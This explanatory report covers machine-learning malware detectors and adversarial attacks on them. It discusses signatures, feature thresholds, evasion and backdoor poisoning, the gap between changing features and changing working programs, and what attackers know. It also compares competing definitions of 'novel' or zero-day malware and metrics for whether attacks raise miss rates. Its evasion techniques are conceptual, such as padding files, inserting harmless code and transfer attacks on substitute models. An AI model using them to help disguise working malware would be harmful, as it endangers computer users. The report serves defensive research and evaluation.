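# Novel malware and adversarial attacks: do attacks on machine-learning detectors make unseen malware more likely to get through?

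## How does a machine-learning malware detector work, and how is it attacked?

Malware is software that does deliberate harm on someone else's computer, for example by stealing data or encrypting files for ransom. A malware detector is a program that sorts files into malicious and harmless, ideally before anyone runs them. Early antivirus software did this by comparing each file with a catalogue of known malware. Many current products add a statistical model trained on large collections of malicious and harmless files. These models are useful mainly because they can flag malicious files that nobody has catalogued. But they also have a weakness that a catalogue lacks, because an attacker can alter a malicious file so that it statistically resembles harmless software and still works. Whether this makes new malware more likely to get through depends partly on how the models work and partly on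 what an attacker can change.

### Signatures, learned detectors and behaviour

A signature is a pattern, typically a run of bytes, that an analyst has extracted from a known malicious file. Any file containing the pattern counts as malware. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) note in their survey of the field, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, that signatures are tedious to extract and that attackers can escape them by encrypting or repacking a file, which changes its bytes without changing what the program does.

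Signatures do offer speed and few false alarms. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer detector modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. For the first layer, they collected public signatures and discarded any that flagged a harmless training file, which left 236. That layer correctly classified about 13% of the test files, with a negligible number of false alarms. The files it did not classify went on to the machine-learning layers.

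A learned detector is trained on labelled examples of malicious and benign files rather than given a list of patterns. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output separates the two groups as well as it can. The input can come from static analysis, which examines a file without running it, or from behavioural (or dynamic) analysis, which runs the file in an isolated sandbox and records which files it touches and which servers it contacts.

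In principle, behavioural analysis can reveal more than static analysis, because some malware unpacks its harmful code only in memory. But it is slow, and some malware can recognise a sandbox and stay inactive. In Ponte and colleagues' detector, extracting static features took about 0.26 seconds per file, while emulating the program's behaviour took about 8.1 seconds. The behavioural model was also less accurate on its own. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that static methods predominate, and most of the published attacks target them.

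### From file to verdict

He and colleagues divide the life of a learned detector into four stages: assembling a dataset, extracting features, training a model and deploying it. To assemble *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled files using VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did on a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance. They discarded the files in between. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns largely from the later judgments of other detectors.

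Now take one Windows program that a user has just downloaded. Feature-extraction software turns it into a list of 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how random its bytes look, the sizes of its internal sections, the functions it borrows from Windows, matches with 76 telltale text patterns and details of its digital signature. The model, here a large set of decision trees, combines the numbers into one score between 0 and 1. In symbols, with z for the file, φ for feature extraction, h for the model and τ for the threshold:

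x = φ(z), and the detector flags z if h(x) ≥ τ.

Some detectors learn their own features instead of using hand-designed ones. MalConv, a neural network, learns them from up to about two megabytes of a file's raw bytes. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on identical data. On test files not used in training, MalConv and decision trees both reached an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one measure, with 1 as perfect. On files dated from 2019 to 2022, up to five years newer than the training data, the trees averaged 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. High accuracy at launch is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work later.

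Someone has to choose the threshold score at which the detector flags a file as malicious. The table shows the trade-off between missed malware and false alarms, using invented numbers for a detector that has scored 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files.

| Threshold | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 985 | 50 | 98.5% | 5% |
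| 0.80 | 945 | 10 | 94.5% | 1% |
| 0.97 | 850 | 1 | 85% | 0.1% |

The detection rate is the share of malicious files flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both. The middle row is close to a real result from Joyce and colleagues, who measured a detection rate of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their test set held 303,000 files of each kind, so that is roughly 3,000 false alarms and 16,700 missed malicious files.

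A false-positive rate of 1% causes many false alarms on an ordinary computer, because nearly every file is harmless. If 100 files in 100,000 are malicious, a detector with that rate and a detection rate of about 94% catches about 94 of them and wrongly flags 999 harmless files. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks therefore need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. A detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate. Researchers commonly fix the false-positive rate first, often at 1%, and then compare detection rates. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), for instance, sets its threshold on validation files kept apart from the training data.

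A layered product may use two thresholds. The faster versions of the system that Ponte and colleagues built immediately label a file harmless if its static score is very low and malicious if it is very high. Only the uncertain files go to the slow behavioural layer. The version that was quickest to train still detected about 96% of malware, with a false positive rate of about 1%. But setting a wide range of scores as "clearly harmless" also helps attackers, because malware that scores in that range never reaches the behavioural layer.

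### Families and variants

Analysts group malware into families, which are sets of malicious programs that share code or behaviour and carry one name, usually given by antivirus firms. A variant is a member of a family that differs from the others in some details, perhaps because its author added a function or just repacked the file. A small change like this can defeat a signature without changing most of the features a learned detector uses.

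Malware families vary widely in size. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in EMBER2024's training and test files. Twelve of them supplied 34% of all the malicious files, while 3,124 had five files or fewer. A detector can therefore reach a high average detection rate mostly by recognising variants of a few large families. The family names are also estimates, which a software tool inferred from the labels that different antivirus products had attached. About 260,000 malicious files were left without a family name. These uncertain and missing names complicate any definition of "novel" malware that relies on families.

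### Evasion and poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which comes after training, the attacker alters a malicious file without changing the detector, so that the detector classifies the file as harmless but the file still works. In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker plants samples in the training data so that the resulting detector misses malware the attacker has chosen. In the backdoor form of poisoning, the planted samples train the model to associate some pattern with harmless software, and the attacker later adds that pattern to real malware. A backdoor attacker therefore needs to influence both the training data and the later file. Attackers could influence the training data because developers often gather samples from public repositories and retrain on newly found files.

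Evasion and poisoning attacks are both older than today's detectors. NIST traces evasion of linear spam filters to work from 2004, and the first poisoning attacks to a 2006 study of systems that generated signatures for computer worms.

A toy detector shows why evasion is possible. Suppose it uses four yes/no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

- A: the program starts itself whenever the computer boots (weight +3)
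- B: the file contains an unusually large block of data (weight +1)
- C: the program has ordinary windows and menus (weight −1)
- D: the file contains ordinary help text (weight −2)

The score is 3A + B − C − 2D, and the detector flags any file that scores 2 or more. Unlike the scores above, this one can exceed 1. A malicious program that has only feature A scores 3, so the detector flags it. If its author adds some help text, without removing anything harmful, the score falls to 3 − 2 = 1 and the file passes. The negative weight on D was reasonable given the training data, where help text was associated with harmless software, but anyone can add help text to any program.

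Real detectors have more features than the toy and usually more complicated models. Li and colleagues describe Drebin, an Android detector that, like the toy, is linear and uses yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a given permission. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that padding a file with useless content can change almost any static feature, so static detectors in general are widely exposed to this kind of attack. It proposes a detector whose score can never go down when content is added. In the toy, that means dropping the two negative weights. Adding help text to malware then no longer lowers its score, but a harmless backup program that starts at boot now scores 3 however many menus and help pages it has.

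### Changing the numbers and changing the program

Changing A from 1 to 0 is enough to lower the toy score on paper. But if the malware has to start at boot to function, no working version of the program matches the new list of numbers.

Researchers call the first kind of change a feature-space attack and the second, a change to the actual program, a problem-space attack. With images the gap between them is small, because an attacker can alter any pixel independently and the result is still an image. Programs are much harder to alter safely. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, list three things that must be preserved: the file format, the ability to run and the malicious function. Changing a single byte of stored data may keep the format valid but still crash the program. They describe one published attack that converted malware into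 a greyscale picture and altered the picture, as one would to fool an image classifier. The altered picture misled the detector, but the corresponding program could not run properly. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also requires a valid, executable file with its original payload intact.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out the relation formally. Let T be a change to program z, x the program's original features and δ the change in features that the attacker wants. What the attacker gets is

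φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for side-effect features, the extra changes that come along because the program has to remain valid. The toy detector has one. Help text takes up room, so adding it may switch on feature B as well.

| Version of the file | A | B | C | D | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | flagged |
| Help text added, on paper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | passes |
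| Help text added, real file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | flagged |
| Menus added as well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |

It follows from the formal treatment that if no permitted change to the feature list gets past the detector, no change to the program will either. A real attack is therefore possible only if a feature-space attack is. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change through some valid change to the program. This is generally not possible with software, so the attacker has to search among the changes that are possible. A study that alters only feature lists therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not whether working malware can exploit it.

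Attackers can sometimes alter malware to evade a detector and still have it work. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and evaded both the Drebin detector and a hardened version of it, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Each altered app took minutes to produce on average, but they assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector.

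### What the attacker knows

An attacker with that much knowledge, who has the model, its features and its training data, is called a white-box attacker. In the toy case, such an attacker reads the weights and targets D directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be a score or just a verdict, and has to learn by submitting files and observing the results. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. NIST treats white-box tests mainly as a measure of the worst case and considers black-box attacks the most practical.

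An attacker can also practise on a substitute model instead of the target. The attacker trains or obtains the substitute, alters files until they fool it, and then tries them on the real detector. Such transfer attacks can work because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping associations. For example, if help text lowers the score in one detector, it may well do so in another. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that malware altered to evade one model can also evade a different one.

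Ponte and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge of a detector helps by adding content to 700 malicious programs under four assumptions about what the attacker knew. The least informed attacker had only a substitute model, while the others knew the signatures, the static model, or both. The share of altered files that fooled both the model they were made against and the full three-layer system rose with the attacker's knowledge. Secrecy mattered most for the signature layer. In the most robust version of the system, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. None of these attacks targeted the behavioural layer directly or used feedback from the whole system, so a more persistent attacker could do at least as well.

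## What counts as novel malware?

The attacks described so far start from malware that a detector already catches. Whether they also help new malware evade detection depends on what "new" means. Researchers use "novel" and "zero-day" in at least five ways, and a file can be new by one definition but not by another.

### Five definitions

The narrowest definition concerns how an attacker gets into a computer. NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* as "an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system should prevent, and "zero days" is how long the product's maker has had to fix it. The malware itself doesn't have to be new under this definition. An attacker could use an undisclosed flaw to install a program that antivirus companies have known about for ten years.

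Under a second definition, malware is novel if it is dated later than the files a detector was trained on. Researchers use a time-split test for this, training the detector on files up to some day and testing it on later ones. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the next 12. A file's date is the day someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, which may be long after its author wrote it. In *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from analysts' reports, about 6% of samples reached VirusTotal only after an analyst had published a report on them. A later file can also be almost identical to an earlier one, since the EMBER2024 team removed near-duplicates only within each week. Time-split tests therefore mostly measure how well a detector handles the ordinary flow of malware, much of which consists of variants.

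The third definition counts malware as novel if its family is new to the detector. In a held-out-family test, researchers remove every sample of one or more families from the training data and test whether the detector catches them. *VOLTRON* (2025) describes this as simulating zero-day conditions. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) does the same with 16 ransomware families, calls them "zero-day", and reports that detection varied a good deal between families. *Phantomware* (2026) uses a milder version, which leaves five samples of the family in the training data to imitate the early days of a campaign. MalConv caught all ten test samples for 34 of 57 families and missed between one and nine for each of the others. These tests measure how well patterns learned from other families carry over to a new one.

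Antivirus companies often use a fourth definition, under which malware is novel if it has no signature yet. IBM's *What is a zero-day exploit?* calls this "zero-day malware" and distinguishes it from a zero-day exploit. EMBER2024 contains a set of 6,315 files that meet a stricter version of this definition: no product on VirusTotal flagged them at first, and at least five did later. These files were new to the antivirus industry, but not necessarily to the model under test. They come from the whole collection period, so some may belong to families with thousands of samples in the training data.

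Finally, some researchers alter known malware, or generate artificial examples from it, and label the results "zero-day". A test on such files measures how well a detector handles the particular changes the researchers thought to make. This fifth definition also covers files altered by evasion attacks, which makes it true by definition that attacks let more novel malware through. That claim is only interesting if "novel" refers to malware that was already unlike the training data before anyone altered it to fool a detector.

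Authors do not always distinguish between these meanings. *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) is about vulnerabilities, but the "zero-day" research it reviews includes a study of the Drebin apps, which date from 2010 to 2012. It also compares its own accuracy with that of a malware study, although the two involve different tasks. In comments published in PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer in 2024 asked how a study on unknown malware families had detected zero-day attacks when its dataset contained none. The objection was fair under NIST's definition but not under the held-out-family definition.

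### What happens in zero-day attacks

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, as NIST defines them, in records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They listed the named threats known to exploit vulnerabilities that were already public, then gathered the digital fingerprints of files that antivirus software had detected under those names. They searched a log of past downloads for the same files. If one had appeared before the vulnerability became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

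The search turned up 18 vulnerabilities, 11 of which had no earlier record of use in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of malware variants exploiting each flaw rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

These figures are rough. The method needs exact copies of a file, so it missed 24 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, most of them exploited by malware that changes its bytes with each copy. It also counts a file as an exploit because of the name the file later received. Malware can acquire new exploits as it develops, so an early file given that name may not have contained the exploit.

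Still, the study shows why a new vulnerability differs from a new malware family. Bilge and Dumitras linked one Windows flaw to Conficker and four other worms, all active before the flaw was disclosed. In a held-out-family test, these worms count as several families, but under NIST's definition they share one novelty, the flaw.

Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, asked where the novelty lies. They collected 42 incidents from four recent years, using vulnerability databases and security companies' reports. They added two public lists of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, one with 380 records from Google's Project Zero and one with 892 from the website zero-day.cz. After accounting for overlaps, they had 937 records. They used ChatGPT for a first classification of each record by the kind of flaw involved, then checked the results by hand.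 For the 42 incidents, they also judged what was new about each attack.

Every documented incident involved an undisclosed vulnerability, which the attackers generally used in familiar ways. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Running code remotely is a very old goal, but the flaw was newly discovered after going unnoticed for more than eight years.

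Jibunoh and colleagues criticise research on intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks or computers for signs of attack. Many such systems learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, and their designers often present this as zero-day detection. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that if real zero-day attacks involve ordinary behaviour, success at spotting unusual behaviour is weak evidence that a system can stop them. They also criticise a study that reported high zero-day detection rates on simulated data. They advise putting more effort into finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

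The finding follows partly from the choice of cases, because Project Zero and zero-day.cz list only exploited vulnerabilities. An attack with new behaviour but no new vulnerability could not have appeared there. The claim about familiar behaviour rests mainly on the 42 incidents, and Jibunoh and colleagues did not run a detector on any of them. If an attacker gets in through an unknown flaw but then behaves as earlier attackers did, a detector trained on past attacks has a reasonable chance of noticing. Attacks are harder to detect when their activity looks normal throughout. Jibunoh and colleagues say this was often true of attacks using Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, or the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

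### Does the criticism apply to malware files?

A malware detector classifies files, and most malicious files may not exploit any vulnerability, let alone an undisclosed one. Of the 1.6 million malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets, fewer than 0.2% are tagged with a vulnerability they exploit. This is surely an undercount, because the tags depend on what antivirus products report, and a program that arrived through an exploit need not contain it. But a great deal of malware gets in because somebody opened an attachment or installed a malicious program.

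Jibunoh and colleagues' criticism applies in part. They are right about vocabulary, because catching a held-out ransomware family does not amount to stopping a zero-day attack in NIST's sense, and a paper that calls the family "zero-day" may lead readers to think it does. Their advice to concentrate on vulnerabilities applies less well, since fixing every flaw would not stop malware that users install themselves. Their main finding, that the behaviour is usually familiar, is little help to a static detector, which does not observe behaviour. Two programs that behave the same way can have very different bytes and structure.

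A hypothetical example shows how much the five definitions differ. Suppose a detector's training data ends in September. In November, someone uploads a password stealer to VirusTotal. It belongs to a family with thousands of samples in the training data, but its author has rewritten parts of it by hand and repacked it. No antivirus product flags it on the first day, but 20 do a month later. It spreads as an email attachment and exploits no software flaw.

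| Definition of "novel" | Relevant fact | Is the file novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits an undisclosed vulnerability | The victim has to open it | No |
| Dated after the training data | It first appeared in November | Yes |
| Family absent from training | The training data has thousands of relatives | No |
| Missed by every antivirus product at first | Nobody flagged it on day one | Yes |
| Synthetic variant of known malware | A criminal wrote it for real use | No |

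Under some of these definitions, whether a file counts as new can change even though the file doesn't. If the attacker delivers the same program through an undisclosed flaw in a PDF reader, it becomes part of a zero-day attack under NIST's definition, but the detector's score stays the same. If an antivirus company gives the rewritten version its own name, it may count as new under the family definition. Once the detector's developers retrain it on November's files, the program is no longer new by date. Of the five definitions, only date and family compare a file with the detector's training data, and family is closer to the idea of unfamiliar malware.

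### Unknown unknowns

Even the family definition leaves out how the detector responds. The term "unknown unknown" partly covers this, but it has two meanings.

One comes from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that meet categories absent from their training data. Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks*, argue that most detectors wrongly assume a closed world, in which every kind of input has already appeared in training. Suppose the training data contains M classes, C₁ to C_M. A conventional classifier takes a file's features x and estimates the probability of each label y as

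P(y | x; C₁, …, C_M).

In reality there are also unknown classes, U₁ to U_Ω, so the best possible classifier would use

P(y | x; C₁, …, C_M, U₁, …, U_Ω).

Nobody can compute the second expression without samples of the unknown classes, and nobody has any. The classifier instead divides the whole space of possible files among the classes it knows, including regions where it has no data. Rudd and colleagues call the resulting danger open space risk. Formally, it is the share of the space labelled as a known class that the classifier should have labelled "unknown".

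Rudd and colleagues argue that malware detectors have this problem even though every file is either malicious or harmless, because each label covers many subclasses, some of which are missing from the training data. They also explain why a detector can be confident when it is wrong. In a linear classifier, a file's score depends on its distance from the boundary between the classes, so a strange file far out on the harmless side is scored as clearly harmless. Decision trees do not become more confident with distance, but they also score every possible file, however unlike the training data.

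Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, tried to detect such cases. They cite the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's description of "unknown unknowns" as a central challenge for robust AI. Their neural network learns to place members of a malware family close together and different families far apart. For a new sample with learned representation z, and family averages μ₁ to μ_K, the outlier score is the squared distance to the nearest average:

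score = minⱼ ‖μⱼ − z‖².

A sample counts as unknown if its outlier score exceeds those of 99% of the training samples. Hassen and Chan tested this on a Microsoft collection of nine malware families, training on six chosen at random and treating the other three as unknown. A random sample from an unknown family had a higher outlier score than a random sample from a known family about 94% of the time, compared with 91% with standard training. On a set of Android malware, the figures were 86% and 78%. All the samples were malicious, so these tests measured whether the method could recognise malware from a new family, not whether it could tell new malware from new harmless programs, which are also unfamiliar.

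The other meaning of "unknown unknown" is an error that a model makes with high confidence, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) use the term this way in *Beat the Machine*, a study of classifiers that screen web pages for offensive content. They call an error a known unknown if the model had low confidence, since a person who reviews doubtful cases would probably find it.

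Routine checks seldom find such errors. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier correctly labels about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A reviewer who picks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the model would misclassify, with larger rewards for more confident mistakes. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. The model had labeled the page harmless with complete confidence in a quarter of the errors they found. The errors also tended to form coherent groups, which suggests that the model was missing whole kinds of page.

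For malware, the two meanings only partly overlap. An unseen family may resemble older malware so closely that the detector flags it with a score near 1. It may also score close to the threshold, where a layered product can send it for slower analysis. If it scores near 0, it passes without further analysis. Only this last case is an unknown unknown in the combined sense, because that kind of file was absent from training and the detector confidently misclassifies it. A member of a well-known family can also score near 0 after an evasion attack, which is a confident error but doesn't involve a new kind of malware.

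An unknown unknown can get past the toy detector with four features without any attack on the detector. For example, a new kind of malware might hide inside an ordinary photo editor, with menus and help text, and act only when the user opens it. It would have both of the features that lower the score and neither of the others, so it would score −3, the lowest possible score, even if its author didn't know the detector existed.

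### Why family names are unreliable

A held-out-family test depends on knowing which files belong to the same family. For large collections, the family names come from antivirus products, which name malware inconsistently. Andromeda, Gamarue and Wauchos are all names for the same family. Artemis and Razy are placeholders that McAfee and Bitdefender use when they have no specific name.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reconciles these names by estimating how often each antivirus product confuses one family with another. The family labels in EMBER2024 come from this tool. On two collections whose labels did not come from antivirus products, ClarAVy named the right family for 64% and 57% of files, compared with 54% and 44% for the best earlier tool tested. Such tools can improve only so far, because no antivirus product gave the true name for nearly 19% of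 the files in the first collection.

Some of the errors are disagreements about what counts as one family. ClarAVy wrongly assigned 168 files to the well-known Zeus family, but 133 of them belonged to Citadel, KINS and other offshoots built from Zeus's source code. Joyce, Everett and colleagues define a family as malicious files that originate from the same source code, so labeling those 133 files as Zeus was arguably correct.

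If researchers hold out Citadel and leave Zeus in the training data, the detector has already trained on much of the "unseen" family, so the held-out-family test is too easy. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) raises the same concern about lineages that appear under different names in two datasets, and it runs a stricter test in which no test family overlaps with the 453 training families. Even this test can miss relatives whose names don't reveal the connection, or that are among the many files with no family name. The opposite error, giving different families the same name, also happens. ClarAVy put 47 files from 33 other families under the name NukeSped, apparently because antivirus products use it as a catch-all for malware linked to North Korea. A new family that receives an old name in this way is never tested as new.

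Agreement between labelling tools doesn't guarantee that a family name is correct. Bai and colleagues compared ClarAVy and another tool, AVClass2, with the family names in experts' published analyses of 8,172 Android samples. For about 25% of the samples that both tools labelled, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts. Family labels also change; about 19% differed from the originals when researchers rescanned the Drebin collection. Experts disagree with each other as well. Kaspersky called one sample Youzicheng and IBM called it Cookiethief, and Bai and colleagues left it out because they could not tell which was right.

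These mistakes in family names make it harder to tell how a detector performs on families it has not seen. They do not make a detector worse at catching malware if it learns only the labels "malicious" and "harmless", because it never uses family names.

### Why tests contain only stand-ins

Even with better names, researchers could include a file in a test set as malware only after someone had recognised it as malicious. Unrecognised malware is either missing from the test set or, worse, labelled as harmless. For example, malware still undetected at EMBER2024's rescan, which could come as early as 30 days after a file appeared, would enter the data as harmless software. The detector would learn to classify it as harmless, and the test would count that answer as correct.

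This can happen, but it is hard to know how often. Bai and colleagues found samples of Gigabud, an Android malware family that experts had already described, that every antivirus product missed in the available scan. Bilge and Dumitras found zero-day attacks that lasted 312 days on average, which also suggests that 30 days can be too short, although they measured until the vulnerability was disclosed, not until the first antivirus detection. The initially undetected files in EMBER2024 cannot show how often this happens, because each had to be detected eventually to be included.

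Researchers already know the malware families they hold out of training, and that knowledge may have influenced their choice of features. The held-out families also often come from the same years and use the same packing tools as the families left in the training data. Freezing a detector and testing it on malware that turns up afterwards avoids this hindsight, but the test still includes only malware that somebody eventually finds.

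## What would it mean for an attack to raise the chance of evasion?

Researchers can use held-out families to test whether attacks help novel malware get past a detector, though these families are imperfect stand-ins. The test needs more than one number, because the answer depends on how much of the new malware the detector would have missed without an attack and on how an attack affects the kinds of malware the detector was trained on.

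### Four miss rates and three claims

The simplest suitable design tests a detector on malware from families it trained on and families it didn't, both with and without changes made to fool the detector. Each letter in the table stands for the share of malicious files that the detector misses.

| | Unaltered files | Attacked files |
|---|---|---|
| Known family | a | b |
| Unseen family | c | d |

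The left column holds baseline miss rates. The right column holds total miss rates, which include files that would have got through without an attack. Someone who believes that attacks make novel malware more likely to get through could mean any of three things:

- Higher miss rate: attacks raise the miss rate on novel malware (d is greater than c).
- Larger effect: attacks raise the miss rate more on novel malware than on known malware (d − c is greater than b − a).
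- Carry-over: an attack prepared only on known malware also raises the miss rate on novel malware.

An attack can raise the miss rate on novel malware even if its effect on known malware is as large or larger. It can also do so without carrying over from one file to the next, if the attacker works on each new file separately. Carry-over would be especially useful to an attacker who doesn't want to test new malware against the real detector, since testing may give the defender a copy.

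Many studies leave part of the table empty. Ponte and colleagues' benchmark, EXE-Bench, scores detectors on malware newer than the training data and on attacked malware, but the attacks start from 5,000 programs from the same period as the training data. The best detector scored 0.78 on the newer files and 0.80 against attacks, where 1 is perfect. Multiplying these scores doesn't give its performance on files that are both newer and attacked, because nobody knows whether the attacks would work equally well on newer files.

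Comparing a malware family from the detector's training data with one that was left out is also risky, because the second may simply be harder to detect. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes between asking whether one intervention has different effects in different groups and asking how two interventions combine. Researchers can study the second question with malware because they control the training data. They can train one detector with a family and another without it, then test both on the same set of other files from that family. These files count as novel malware only for the second detector, so differences between the files cannot explain the result.

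### From attack success to total misses

Let D be the detection rate before the attack, and let A be the attack success rate, the share of detected files that go undetected after the attack. Of all malicious files, the detector misses 1 − D to begin with. The attack adds D × A, since only detected files can become newly missed. Therefore

total miss rate = (1 − D) + D × A = 1 − D(1 − A),

and the increase is D × A.

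*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives a general version of this split. A classifier's error under attack is the sum of natural error, which exists without an attack, and boundary error, which comes from inputs close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of known malware and 40% of novel malware, and an attack works on half of the files the detector would otherwise catch in each group. Out of 1,000 known malicious files, the detector misses 50 without the attack. The attack gets half of the other 950 past the detector, which raises the misses to 525. Out of 1,000 novel malicious files, the detector misses 600 without the attack, and the attack gets half of the other 400 through, which raises the misses to 800. The same attack success rate adds 47.5 percentage points to the miss rate for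 known malware and 20 points for novel malware.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 90% of the novel malware it would need to disguise, perhaps because the detector catches those files only narrowly. Misses then rise from 60% to 96%, but this increase of 36 points is still smaller than the increase for known malware. No attack could add more than 40 points for novel malware, because the detector catches only 40% of it. So the claim that attacks have a larger effect on novel malware, measured in points, is false in this example whatever the attack's success rate on novel files.

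The formula assumes that files the detector already missed stay missed. This is reasonable if the attacker can check each file first, since they don't need to alter one that already gets through. It is less safe if the attacker alters every file without checking, because an alteration can make a file look more suspicious. With the toy detector described earlier, for instance, extra text can create an unusually large block of data, which raises the score.

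If a share R of the previously missed files becomes detectable, the increase is

D × A − (1 − D) × R.

With R at 20%, the increase in the chance of evasion for known malware in the example falls only from 47.5 points to 46.5. For novel malware, with A at 50%, it falls from 20 points to 8, and if R were above one third, the attack would lower the chance of evasion. A study of blind attacks on novel malware therefore has to alter the files the detector missed, too, and count how many it now catches.

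All these figures also hold only if every attacker uses the attack. If attackers altered only one novel file in ten this way, a 20-percentage-point increase in the miss rate for those files would raise the overall miss rate by 2 points.

### Points, ratios and odds

Besides comparing two increases in percentage points, one could divide the miss rate after the attack by the miss rate before it, or do the same with the odds of a miss, which are the number of misses per detection. The table applies all three measures to the example and adds a still stronger attack on novel malware.

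| Malware | D | A | Misses before and after | Increase in points | Miss rate multiplied by | Odds of a miss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 95% | 50% | 5% → 52.5% | 47.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Novel | 40% | 50% | 60% → 80% | 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Novel | 40% | 90% | 60% → 96% | 36 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Novel | 40% | 95% | 60% → 98% | 38 | 1.6 | 33 |

In the last row, the effect on novel malware is larger than the effect on known malware when measured in odds, but smaller in percentage points or as a ratio. Points and ratios can also disagree. If the attack on known malware succeeded only 30% of the time, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 33.5%, or 28.5 points. The attack on novel malware, which succeeds 90% of the time, would then add more points (36), but the miss rate for known malware would still grow by a larger factor (6.7 against 1.6).

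Medical researchers have the same problem when they test two treatments together. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, consider trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. Two treatments interact if the effect of one depends on the other. In points, the interaction is the rate with both, minus the two rates with only one, plus the rate with neither. For the malware table, that is

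d − b − c + a.

With a 50% attack success rate on both kinds of malware, this is 0.80 − 0.525 − 0.60 + 0.05 = −0.275. The attack raises the evasion rate by 27.5 fewer percentage points for novel malware than for known malware. But it also halves the detection rate for both, from 95% to 47.5% for known malware and from 40% to 20% for novel malware, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. Walter and Belo note that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. Similarly, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. Finding some interaction between novelty and attacks is therefore almost guaranteed, and means little until someone says which scale matters.

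Percentage points seem the best measure for the claim that attacks have a larger effect on unseen malware, because they correspond to extra malicious files that get through. Ratios make almost any attack on a good detector look large, since the starting miss rate is so small. Readers can calculate either comparison if researchers publish all four miss rates, for seen and unseen malware with and without the attack.

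### Why an attack success rate is not enough

An attack success rate leaves out malware that the detector already missed. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, defines it in the usual way, as the share of originally detected samples that evade detection after alteration. A detector that catches almost nothing can therefore have a low attack success rate. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared attack success only on malware that all nine of their detectors caught. The detector with the lowest average attack success rate against an attack that alters the programs themselves, about 3%, caught just 31% of unaltered malware.

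Studies use different denominators for the success rate. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) measures success as the proportion of altered malware that the detector classifies as harmless. If the altered files include ones the detector already missed, this is the total miss rate. On novel malware with a 40% detection rate, an attack that changes nothing would then score 60%. EXE-Bench also counts every attacked file, although it reports the share still detected. A reader who compared success rates with different denominators could easily conclude that attacks work better on novel malware when only the definition had changed.

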